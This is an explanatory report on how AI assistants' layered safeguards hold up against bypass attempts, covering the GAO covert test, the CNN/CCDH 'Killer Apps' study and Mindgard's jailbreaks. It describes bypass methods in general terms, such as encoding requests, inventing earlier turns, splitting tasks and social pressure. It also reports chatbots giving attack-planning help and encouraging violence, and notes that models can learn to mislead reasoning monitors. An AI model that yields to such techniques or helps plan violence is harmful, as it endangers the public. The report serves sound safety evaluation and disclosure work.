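# How well AI assistants' safeguards hold against informal attempts to bypass them

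## What are safeguards, and what counts as a bypass?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. That writing covers subjects that people could use to cause harm, such as chemistry, medicine and computer security, so developers try to stop their assistants from helping with certain requests. A safeguard is any measure with that purpose, including training, filters, monitoring and action against a user's account. A bypass occurs when an assistant gives help that its safeguards should have prevented, and a jailbreak is a prompting technique that produces bypasses.

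People who look for bypasses include curious users, journalists, government investigators, professional testers and some who mean harm. No current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress. The office says this is because these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. For example, a student, a safety officer and a poisoner might all ask the same question about a toxic chemical.

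### One request and the layers it meets

Developers build the first safeguard into an AI assistant by training its model on human feedback. Annotators rate the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the kind of answer they rated well. If a user asks for a working method to make a chemical weapon, that answer is a refusal. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they construct their own attacks and train the model to handle them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 contributors, describes adversarial training as effective but imperfect. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers with a new idea have an advantage at first.

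A model with this refusal training can use the whole conversation to decide how to respond, but it cannot check who is typing or why. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) summarises two further weaknesses that Wei and colleagues identified: the aims of being helpful and being safe can conflict, and a model may not apply its safety training to situations unlike those it trained on. Language is an example of the second weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

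In a well-defended assistant the request also goes to a classifier, a separate model that screens text. If the classifier flags the request, the system blocks it. What happens next varies. When a biology request to Claude Fable 5 triggers the classifier, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sends the request to a less capable model instead. (A tester who overlooks that switch could credit the weaker model's answer to the stronger one.)

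An input classifier checks only the request, not the answer, and users can disguise a request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes encoding text or converting it to images as ways to get a request past outside filters. Even an undisguised request can be ambiguous. Anthropic points out that in cybersecurity, a hired security tester and an attacker may want the same actions from the model, and the text seldom shows who is asking or who authorised the work. The company therefore sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and users experience it as false refusals, in which legitimate requests are blocked.

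If the request gets through, a monitor can still check how the model processes it. Some monitors read the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Others read the model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer. If the model works out what a disguised request means, traces of that may appear in its reasoning or activations even when the user's wording hides it. There is some evidence for this in the case of activations. Zhao and colleagues, whose work is also summarised in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, found that open-weight models (models anyone can download) encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some attacks weakened the refusal signal but left the model's representation of harm intact. A monitor could in principle detect that remaining signal, but this doesn't establish whether it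 would work in a commercial assistant under attack. Bengio and colleagues caution that current activation monitors lack robustness, and that a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning can learn to mislead whoever reads it.

The next safeguard is output screening, in which a classifier checks the assistant's answer. This helps against disguised requests, because an answer has to be legible to be useful to the attacker. It is weak against a user who splits a harmful task into innocuous pieces, because each answer is harmless on its own. If the user spreads the pieces over separate conversations, a filter that checks one answer at a time cannot connect them.

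Developers can make that connection by monitoring accounts over time. If they find a pattern of malicious use, they may suspend the account, but by then the assistant may already have given the help. Bengio and colleagues add that some forms of misuse are hard to detect and that enforcement can affect people doing useful safety research. Because each layer has its own gaps, they say, developers may need several at once to prevent certain harms, an approach known as defence in depth.

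### Four events that go by one name

When a model has several layers of safeguards, people can disagree about whether getting past one of them counts as a bypass. In June 2026 an AI researcher published what looked like a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it was not one. The company said that the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, that this was a well-known limitation of nearly all language models, and that independent classifiers still guarded against the most dangerous uses. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the word more broadly. It defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, and it counts refusal training as one of those safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the narrow usage, but its technical point is fair, because if the classifiers run separately,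 talking the model out of a refusal does not switch them off.

It helps to ask which of the following happened.

1. The assistant answers a plain request that it should refuse. The user needs no technique. Either the safeguards failed outright or the developer drew the line somewhere the tester did not expect. On the gravest subjects this has become rare: in chemistry and explosives, the models that Timm and colleagues tested in mid-2026 refused almost every request in its plain form.
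2. One reworded request succeeds once. Assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail four times and work on the fifth. A single success proves that the bypass can happen. It gives almost no information about how often.
3. A technique succeeds repeatedly. The tester can produce the result again, on the same request or on similar ones, and so can somebody else. At this point the developer has a definite flaw to fix.
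4. A technique works across a whole subject area. This is a universal jailbreak, and each study sets its own threshold for it. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Anthropic gives no percentage, and speaks of a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards.

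A headline that an assistant "gave out weapons advice" could describe any of the four, and their implications differ greatly. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps, and a person with a broad technique is more likely to get answers for all of them.

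Anthropic has put this reasoning into a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. The scale grades a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. But Anthropic can raise the grade if a narrow or unreliable technique produces a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software. So a one-off success is usually minor, but someone has to check the output before concluding that it is.

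### Why the app and the developer interface can differ

Most people use a model through an app. Software developers use it through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. The app and the API can handle the same question differently.

Part of the reason is that API callers control more of the input. In an app, the company that runs it writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation and that the model treats as more trustworthy than a user's words. Over an API, the caller can write the system prompt and can also supply earlier turns of the conversation, including invented ones in which the assistant complies with similar requests. Timm and colleagues used both methods in their attacks. Users of an ordinary chat window have much less scope to do either.

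Refusal training is part of the model itself, but the safeguards around the model can also differ depending on who runs the deployment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an association of large AI developers, notes that classifiers and the monitoring of end users may also be relevant to downstream developers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. A tutoring app might have stricter filters than the API it uses, or it might have none of its own and rely on whatever the model's maker applies to all traffic. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove even the refusal training.

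Settings also affect how well safeguards hold. Timm and colleagues ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, on the grounds that longer reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. An app that runs the same model with less reasoning may be easier to bypass, but its users also have fewer ways to attack it. A result from one way of accessing the model is therefore weak evidence about the other unless someone has tested both.

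### Informal tests and red teaming

An informal test is a largely improvised attempt to bypass safeguards through ordinary access, with no fixed experimental protocol. For example, a reporter might spend an evening trying to talk a chatbot into something it should refuse. Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find weaknesses. It differs from informal testing in its organisation, not in the skill of the testers, since some hobbyists are very good at finding bypasses.

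Informal tests are good at showing that something can happen. They use the product as the public gets it, and a single well-documented success can refute a claim that an assistant never gives a certain kind of help. But the tester may not have counted the failed attempts, may have changed the wording each time, and may have stopped at the first success, so these tests are a poor guide to how often it happens. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, argues that such ad hoc testing is hard to defend as evidence. It recommends starting with a taxonomy of attacks, so that a tester can state what a test covered and another can repeat it.

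Organised research on jailbreaks also draws on informal work. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from published research and code, and from social media, forums and chat servers where enthusiasts trade methods. They mostly adapted these instead of copying them, because providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely. So when a famous prompt stops working, the idea behind it may still work.

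Red teaming makes it possible to compare models. Timm and colleagues drew on the same pool of attacks for every model, 1,000 assembled at random by a program and 500 put together by hand by an experienced tester. Red teaming can also lead directly to repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, passes its findings to developers, who try to fix the problem and report back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic does have a programme through which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

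When a red team finds no way past a model's safeguards, that result covers only the attacks it tried. Timm and colleagues used static attacks, which the attacker prepares in advance and does not change in response to the target's answers. They left out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to those answers, though they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them across models.

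### The position in May 2024

*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024 by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), reports an early government red-teaming exercise that gives a baseline. The institute's staff tested the safeguards of four publicly available models, identified only by colour. They put harmful questions to each model through its API, first plainly and then with an attack. Some questions came from a public benchmark called HarmBench and others from a private set.

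The attacks were relatively simple. Each either put the question into a template or followed a short procedure that a program could run. The staff tuned one attack per model on a small set of questions, then tested it on questions they had held back to check that it worked beyond the ones used for tuning. They used an automated grader, supported by human experts, to determine whether the model had complied.

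Without an attack, most of the models complied with relatively few questions, though one answered 28 percent of the private set. With an attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the range at 90 to 100 percent. These rates are partly due to allowing five attempts. For a single attempt on the private questions, Data Phoenix, a news site, gives 56 to 100 percent. The attacks did not appear to make the models less competent, since accuracy did not fall substantially when the staff applied the same attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects.

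In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with any of their 1,500 attacks, so the 2024 result no longer applies to the best-defended systems.

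## What did the US government's covert test of four chatbots find?

In spring 2026, a few months before those tests, US government investigators tried an easier task. They wanted information that would help someone plan one attack, not a technique that works across a whole subject area, and they got it from all four assistants they tried: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Government Accountability Office's report on the exercise, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026, and the agency released it on 18 November.

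Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO normally reviews the government's work, but this time it tested private companies' products without telling the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's report makes no recommendations.

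### How the investigators set up the test

The fullest account of the method is in Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a blog post by a technology entrepreneur who cites the GAO report. GAO picked the four platforms using an April 2026 survey and web-traffic data on US usage. It randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario in which the aim was to kill or injure many people with an explosive device, and the other two to one in which the aim was to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving an assistant the scenario they expected it to handle worst. But each assistant faced only one scenario, so the test doesn't show how it would have handled the other.

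GAO labeled the platforms A to D in its results and did not publish which letter belongs to which company. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, which were the consumer models that spring. Some of those names cover several releases, so they don't identify the exact models.

The investigators used individual accounts under invented identities, designed to look like ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with the free versions and later bought subscriptions to Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok to get higher usage limits.

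The investigators began with prewritten prompts drawn from academic studies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a US government agency) and MITRE (a non-profit research organisation). According to Brinsa, these prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each follow-up on the assistant's last answer, and this approach worked.

That detail rests on Brinsa's account alone, though it is plausible, since providers patch prompts that circulate widely.

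Brinsa is also the only source for the stopping rule. He says a test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests ended in less than 12 working hours. The preset time limit and random assignment put the exercise somewhere between an informal test and organised red teaming. Each result is the time to a first success, and the investigators did not test how often they could repeat it.

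### What the assistants refused and what they supplied

GAO says that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that both assistants in the explosives scenario refused at first. One of the assistants in the grid scenario also refused at first when the investigators asked for a particular part of the plan. All three later gave the information, which GAO attributes to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO withheld the prompts and the details of the techniques to prevent others from repeating the exercise, so outsiders cannot tell which technique worked.

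Each platform took less than 12 hours. All four suggested a method and a location, and three suggested a time. GAO cautions that the hours needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

That caution matters because the investigators were only posing as novices. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they built the plans from the assistants' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They also started with a stock of published attack prompts. The test is therefore good evidence that an ordinary account is enough to get this information, but much weaker evidence that a real beginner would have got as far in the same time.

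Some of the safeguards acted too late to hinder the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat history, according to Brinsa on the day after testing. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that the auditors could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. GAO's summary lists removals and suspensions alongside refusals as examples of safeguards that its prompts triggered, which could easily lead readers to think that all of them hindered the investigators.

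### What GAO meant by "viable"

GAO called the plans "largely viable", meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided", in the wording Brinsa quotes. It does not mean that an attack would succeed, which would also depend on things like traffic, weather and the police.

The investigators checked the assistants' information with a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies. They also found and photographed materials the assistants had suggested, checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting requirement, and visited the suggested locations. They did not build a device or attack anything. For reasons of safety and time, they changed some checks and left some instructions untested.

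Visiting the places described in the answers is a much firmer check than most jailbreak studies make. An automated grader, like the one the AI Security Institute used in 2024, can judge whether an answer looks like compliance, but not whether a place matches its description. The visits revealed that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some answers overlooked physical barriers.

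Accounts conflict slightly on how serious the mistakes were. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the grid answers had some problems but the explosives answers were "free of hallucinations", meaning the assistants had not made anything up. Yet Homeland Security News Wire says both explosives plans included an exact date, and FedScoop reports only two exact dates across the four tests. If both are right, the wrong date came from an explosives plan. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, which the bomb squad commander had reviewed.

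### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

All four companies sent written responses. Anthropic's criticized the method most sharply, objecting that the models could not be compared because they had not faced the same scenario. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed, and also agreed that the tests captured a single point in time and were too few for statistical significance, with just one per platform. These problems seriously limit any claim about how often an assistant fails or which one is safest. They don't affect the claim that each of the four could fail, because one successful bypass of each is enough to show that.

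Anthropic's other objection is stronger. GAO did not have anyone attempt the same planning without an AI model, so the study cannot measure uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the assistant than with other available sources. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

That reply partly conflicts with GAO's own conclusions. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as conceding that the details were "not novel" and that many are available online, but also as saying that the assistants completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. The hours come from the test, but the weeks or months are an estimate, and nobody can judge its accuracy without a comparison group. GAO also says that an assistant could raise ideas that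 basic research would not readily turn up, which is plausible but can't be assessed without a comparison group either.

Anthropic did not contest the central finding. Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026), a Romanian summary of the CBS report, says the company acknowledged that a determined user may be able to get dangerous content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The company also said it could not verify GAO's results, and it asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable because a developer can fix a specific flaw only if someone shows it the flaw, and the public report leaves out the techniques, which protects against imitators.

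OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed to the plans from what the investigators, their outside research and their own analysis had added. GAO pointed to the description of its methodology and said that ChatGPT did eventually provide information that could be used in an attack. It added that its purpose was to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously. A real attacker would use several sources too, so the mixing hardly matters for that purpose. But it makes it much harder to work out how badly ChatGPT's safeguards failed, and GAO's reply does not help with that.

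SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it varies its moderation by type of account, and that the paid US accounts in the test carry a lower risk rating than free or foreign ones. If a lower rating means lighter moderation, the testers might have met more resistance with free accounts. That could help explain the result, but it is a weak excuse, because anyone willing to pay for a subscription can have a paid account.

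All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), Google stressed that the tests used older models, and an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point to ABC News. They are right that the study cannot show how the products on sale in November behave, and GAO had already acknowledged that it was a snapshot. But GAO did not test the newer versions, so the only evidence of improvement is the companies' own statements.

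OpenAI went further than the other companies by replaying the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and a replay is an easier test than the original because the investigators wrote their follow-ups to fit the answers they were getting. If the newer model refuses where the older one answered, a live investigator would try something else, but the replay continues with follow-ups written for the older model's answers. This makes the replay a static attack, although the original was adaptive. If Brinsa is right about the prewritten prompts, GAO's own test shows how misleading a good result against static attacks can be.

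### Grading answers and grading conversations

OpenAI also graded the original 325 responses and found that three, or less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policies. GAO concluded from the same test that the safeguards had failed. Both findings can be correct because OpenAI and GAO were counting different things.

Walsh gave a similar account in a video interview produced by GAO, FedScoop reports. He described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company, which he did not name. According to the company, about a third of the responses were benign answers, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh granted that this almost showed off the safeguards, but he considered it decisive that "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

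Repeated attempts explain part of the difference. A user who wants one piece of harmful information needs only one bad answer, and can keep asking until it comes. If each answer independently had a 3 in 325 chance of being bad, the chance that all 325 were acceptable would be (1 − 3/325)^325, or about 5 percent. Such an assistant would handle more than 99 percent of requests properly, but would still give at least one bad answer in about 95 percent of tests of that length. Real answers are not independent, since the investigators learned from each one, so a patient attacker's chances could well be better than this calculation suggests.

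Counting single answers also makes safeguards look stronger when a tester is persistent, because each reworded request that is refused raises the share of good answers. A tester who gives up after ten refusals and one who gets the information after a hundred can both report a very high refusal rate, although only the first tester's assistant withheld the information.

A user can also piece together harmful help from answers that each look harmless. Somebody planning a burglary might ask when a museum closes, how long the local police take to respond to an alarm, and where a van can park nearby. A reviewer who sees only one of these answers would probably pass it, but would not if they read all three next to an earlier request for help with a theft that the assistant refused. A count of faulty answers can therefore be close to zero even though the user got everything he needed. The same can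 happen when an assistant refuses a request but offers a safer alternative that supplies a missing piece.

OpenAI's own rules seem to reflect this. The company told GAO that its models should refuse when the context points to illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another setting. By that standard, graders have to read the earlier turns to judge an answer properly. Brinsa presents the 325 responses as a case of grading answers one at a time, but OpenAI's reviewers may have had the earlier turns and still found only three faults.

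Alternatively, those three answers may have contained most of what GAO was after, in which case ChatGPT failed by giving a few bad answers, not through a gradual build-up. A developer can prevent bad answers of this kind by training the model to refuse three specific kinds of request, or by setting an output classifier to catch them. Preventing a build-up of acceptable answers requires a safeguard that follows the whole conversation and becomes stricter once the user has shown what he wants. GAO withheld the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

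## What have journalists, campaigners and hobbyists found?

GAO's test could not show how often the assistants fail. An earlier study is more useful for that because it counted refusals as well as failures. The US broadcaster CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, put short scripted conversations to ten chatbots. CCDH published its report, *Killer Apps*, in March 2026.

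### Ten chatbots and 720 answers

The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in Malay Mail. They tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and two companionship or role-play services, Replika and Character.AI. Voronoi's *Research*, a chart and summary of the results, dates the testing to November and December 2025.

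Every conversation had four prompts. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian account of CNN's report, the testers first asked a question that suggested a troubled state of mind, then one about past violence, and then requested specific information about targets and weapons. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and bombings of religious sites, and the testers ran each of them twice on each chatbot. Only the last two answers in each conversation were scored, which makes 72 per chatbot and 720 in all, matching the total in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. That total includes no second tries, so the testers apparently did not press on after a refusal.

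They sorted the answers into refusals, "not actionable" and "assisted". An assisted answer contained actionable information, meaning details that they judged could help someone who intended violence, such as details about a weapon or a location. This is a broad standard, and Voronoi notes that an assisted answer did not necessarily amount to full instructions.

Some chatbots began to answer and then deleted the text. The testers often managed to save what had appeared, and they counted it as assistance if it was usable. This rule is fair, since a real user could have saved the text too, but it gives no credit for a safeguard that acts a few seconds late.

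Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their scored answers. The spread was wide:

| Chatbot | Assisted (of 72) | Refused (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 72 | 0 |
| Meta AI | 70 | 0 |
| Character.AI | 60 | 12 at most |
| My AI | fewer than 36 | more than 36 |
| Claude | 22 | 49 |

Most of these counts are percentages converted into whole numbers of answers. The other five of the eight assistants are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Replika. The two-answer gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is not meaningful, but the gap between either of them and Claude is far too large to be due to chance.

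The counts record only whether an answer was actionable, so they leave out some of what alarmed people most. Character.AI assisted less often than Perplexity or Meta AI, yet Futurism's *Character.AI Still Hasn't Fixed Its School Shooter Problem We Identified in 2024* calls it the worst offender. One reason to agree is that, as AFP reported, its characters also encouraged violence, at one point suggesting that the user take a gun to a health insurance executive. The study's most widely repeated line, DeepSeek's "Happy (and safe) shooting!", is from one answer out of 720.

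### Plain requests in a suspicious setting

The testers made their requests plainly, without disguising them or inventing an innocent purpose, so the study did not test jailbreaks in the ordinary sense. The first two prompts even gave the chatbot a reason to be suspicious. The results therefore mainly measure how chatbots answer plain requests, and are weak evidence of how well they would resist someone trying to trick them.

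These requests also differ from the ones that leading models now refuse almost every time, such as a plain request for instructions to make explosives. Asking where to find a school map or buy a knife is ordinary on its own, and becomes a warning sign only after questions about revenge on bullies and past attacks on schools. In effect, the study tests whether a chatbot's safeguards take account of what was said earlier in the conversation.

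The chatbots usually did not connect a user's early prompts with the later request. Antena 3 describes many conversations in which a chatbot responded to the early prompts with concern, and even suggested mental health support, but then supplied the location or the weapons advice anyway. Replika steered "Liam" away from the subject of school stabbings, and one prompt later it offered him a map of a school in Dublin. Meta AI rejected a racist claim and then listed knife shops, brands and delivery options. Claude refused a similar question about knives in Dublin and cited the sequence of questions, so at least one model on the market could make the connection.

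Every scenario opened with signs of violent intent, so the test did not measure false refusals. A chatbot that refused every question about knives, maps and rifles would have earned a perfect score. Asking the same chatbots only the last two questions would have shown whether Claude refused 49 times because of the context or out of general caution. The reason it gave in the Dublin case suggests the context mattered, but this is evidence from only one answer.

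Google objected that Gemini had provided nothing actionable "beyond what can be found in a library or on the open web". That is probably true of a school map, but the objection bears more on how much the answers would help an attacker than on whether the safeguards worked. Under the rule on context that OpenAI described to GAO, even providing a map can count as a safeguard failure.

Conversation length cannot explain these results, because the conversations were four prompts long. Failures of this kind are often put down to safeguards weakening as a conversation goes on, and GAO's test suggests that this may well happen. OpenAI told CNN that its own safeguards work more reliably in short, ordinary exchanges. Vinay Rao, who used to run safeguards at Anthropic, told CNN that he would be surprised to get a clear description of how to do harm after only four questions, and would take it very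 seriously.

### What the companies did next

CNN sent all ten companies the complete results, including the questions and answers, which gave them a way to reproduce the failures. Anthropic later asked GAO for the same thing.

Meta replied that it had taken steps to fix "the issue identified" but gave no details. Microsoft said new safety measures had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced newer models. Anthropic and Snap said they regularly review their safeguards. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers that all characters and conversations are fictional, and Replika to its rule that users must be adults. Perplexity disputed the method without explaining what was wrong with it, and said it was consistently the safest of the leading platforms. This is hard to reconcile with its giving assistance in all 72 of its answers. DeepSeek did not reply.

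Google went further than most, saying it had reviewed its current model and found that it responded appropriately to "the vast majority of prompts". As with OpenAI's replay of GAO's requests, nobody outside the company has checked this.

The reply that a newer model has replaced the tested one deserves some suspicion, because CCDH had already seen a newer model do worse. Kaun (2026), a presentation by the organisation, summarises two studies of ChatGPT from 2025. In the first, CCDH set up accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and held two hours of structured conversations with GPT-4o, using a list of 20 questions. Two of the three accounts got a harmful answer within two minutes, and the third within 20 minutes. CCDH judged that 43 percent of its prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse led to harmful responses. When ChatGPT refused, the testers could easily get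 round it by claiming that the information was for a friend or a presentation, so this study, unlike *Killer Apps*, included a simple jailbreak.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and CCDH tested it on the same subjects. The share of responses with harmful content rose to 53 percent. Part of the rise may come from "safe completions", which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 and which aim to give the user a safe partial answer where an older model might have refused outright. A strict judge will find more to object to in a partial answer than in a refusal. The result is too old to apply to the models on sale now, but it does show that a newer model doesn't necessarily have stronger safeguards.

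CCDH has a cause to promote. Kaun's presentation calls on the European Union to apply its Digital Services Act to all chatbots, and to class the large standalone ones with very large search engines, which have extra duties. This is a reason to read CCDH's conclusions closely, but not to doubt its counts, and its partner on the study was a news broadcaster. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, cited Claude when he called the risk "entirely preventable". Claude still assisted in 22 of its 72 answers, although the testers had used no technique to bypass its safeguards. Its record is good evidence that other companies could greatly reduce the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone has yet prevented it.

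In December 2026 a group of 21 American prosecutors asked the companies for a safeguard against much the same weakness, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Chatbots would switch to a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, and the user could not undo the switch by reframing the conversation or calling it role-play. If it worked, the protocol would probably have stopped many of the *Killer Apps* conversations at the third prompt. Some novelists and worried parents would also trigger it, and the proposal, as reported, does not specify how many false refusals would be acceptable.

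### The same chatbots under pressure

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, tried to bypass the safeguards of the two chatbots that had done best, Claude and My AI. In its May 2026 post, *Ten of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning advice*, one of its researchers describes getting such advice from both. The company has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail.

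The post's headline adds together two different measurements. CNN and CCDH counted a chatbot among the eight if it assisted in more than half of its answers to plain requests, whereas Mindgard needed only one success after deliberate manipulation. In the earlier study, Claude and My AI differed from the other chatbots in refusing more often than not, but Claude still assisted 22 times across the scenarios. The post inaccurately describes the two as the only chatbots that had not given such advice. "Eight of ten" and "ten of ten" are therefore not comparable, and a reader who takes the second as an update of the first will think that Claude and My AI got worse.

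Mindgard's findings show that an assistant with a good record on plain requests can still fail when someone is persistent. The researcher used ordinary conversation over several turns, relying on social pressure with Claude and a pretended testing role with My AI. With My AI, one or two prompts were enough to get a less detailed answer.

It is harder to tell how reliable the techniques were. According to the post, Claude produced its plan "after only a few rerolls", meaning regenerated answers, but the post does not say how many rerolls there were or how many other approaches failed first. It names Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 in another. The researcher judged the answers and published only censored extracts. Mindgard claims that it has yet to find a terrible request that its jailbroken Claude refuses. That would make the technique close to universal, but the post does not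 list the requests Mindgard tried, so nobody can check the claim against a threshold like the one Timm and colleagues use.

The developers' responses were poor for different reasons. Snap replied in less than a day. Its security team concluded that the behaviour "may not be ideal" but did not threaten Snapchat's users or infrastructure, and closed the report. That is a reasonable answer from a team that handles intrusions, but it leaves unclear who is responsible for stopping a chatbot from discussing a massacre. Anthropic's address for safety reports returned what seemed to be an automatic message about appealing against an account ban. Mindgard says it followed up five more times in two weeks and heard nothing, although its timeline lists only two of those messages.

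Mindgard was slow too. It dates its discovery of the vulnerabilities to 7 February and its first email to Anthropic to 17 April, ten weeks later, and it published less than three weeks after that. The delay is hard to explain if the technique was as dangerous as Mindgard says in its post. Even so, when a report is misdirected, the developer may not learn of a flaw until the public can read about it, which is the failure Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain of.

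### Fixing the example and missing the class

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard's testers had also got past the safeguards on ChatGPT's image generation, by slightly changing a prompt that people were already sharing widely. OpenAI responded by adding protection, but the testers then said that another variation worked.

Mindgard has a commercial interest in this result too, and the claim about the last variation comes from the testers themselves. But the sequence is believable, because blocking one wording doesn't block the idea behind it. Knowing how many variations failed before one worked would help readers judge OpenAI's repair. The new protection hardly mattered if the testers needed only two variations, but it made the bypass much harder, though still possible, if they needed 500.

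Journalists at Futurism ran into a similar problem with Character.AI, where users create the characters that others talk to. In December 2024 they found dozens of characters modelled on real perpetrators of mass violence, some with hundreds of thousands of views. They needed no jailbreak, and many of the characters had the killers' full names and photographs. The company never answered the journalists' questions, but it deleted the characters listed in their email. In March 2026 a quick keyword search turned up more such characters, some based on the same killers. Deleting reported examples is quick and lets the company show that it acted. A filter on the names of well-known killers would also have caught many of the later characters, but it would have blocked some legitimate ones, such as a character made for a history lesson.

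### Hobbyists and the missing failures

Individual enthusiasts document their attempts the least. One forum author reports spending two to three hours finding a technique that worked on one model, and about three days checking it on others. Most posts give less detail, typically just a screenshot of the answer, which does not show what came before it or whether the prompt works again. Detailed accounts of failure are even rarer. Recorded failures tend to come from organised efforts that had a reason to count them, such as the refusals in *Killer Apps* or the prewritten prompts that reportedly failed for GAO's investigators.

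Even organised exercises do not always leave a useful record. In October 2024 about 40 researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise under a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, and reported 139 workarounds. The results remain unpublished. The models of that time are long out of date, so the figure is now of historical interest. It was hard to interpret even then without knowing whether the testers made 200 attempts or 20,000, or how many of the workarounds were the same idea in different words.

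People publish successful bypasses more readily than failed ones because they gain more from them. A refusal is not news, and reporting a failed attempt wins a security firm no customers and earns a hobbyist little standing on a forum. This can badly skew the public record even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 200 people each try ten prompts on an assistant that gives way once in a thousand attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. The likely result is one or two posts with alarming screenshots and nearly 2,000 unreported refusals. Readers who see only the posts can hardly tell this assistant from one that gives way easily.

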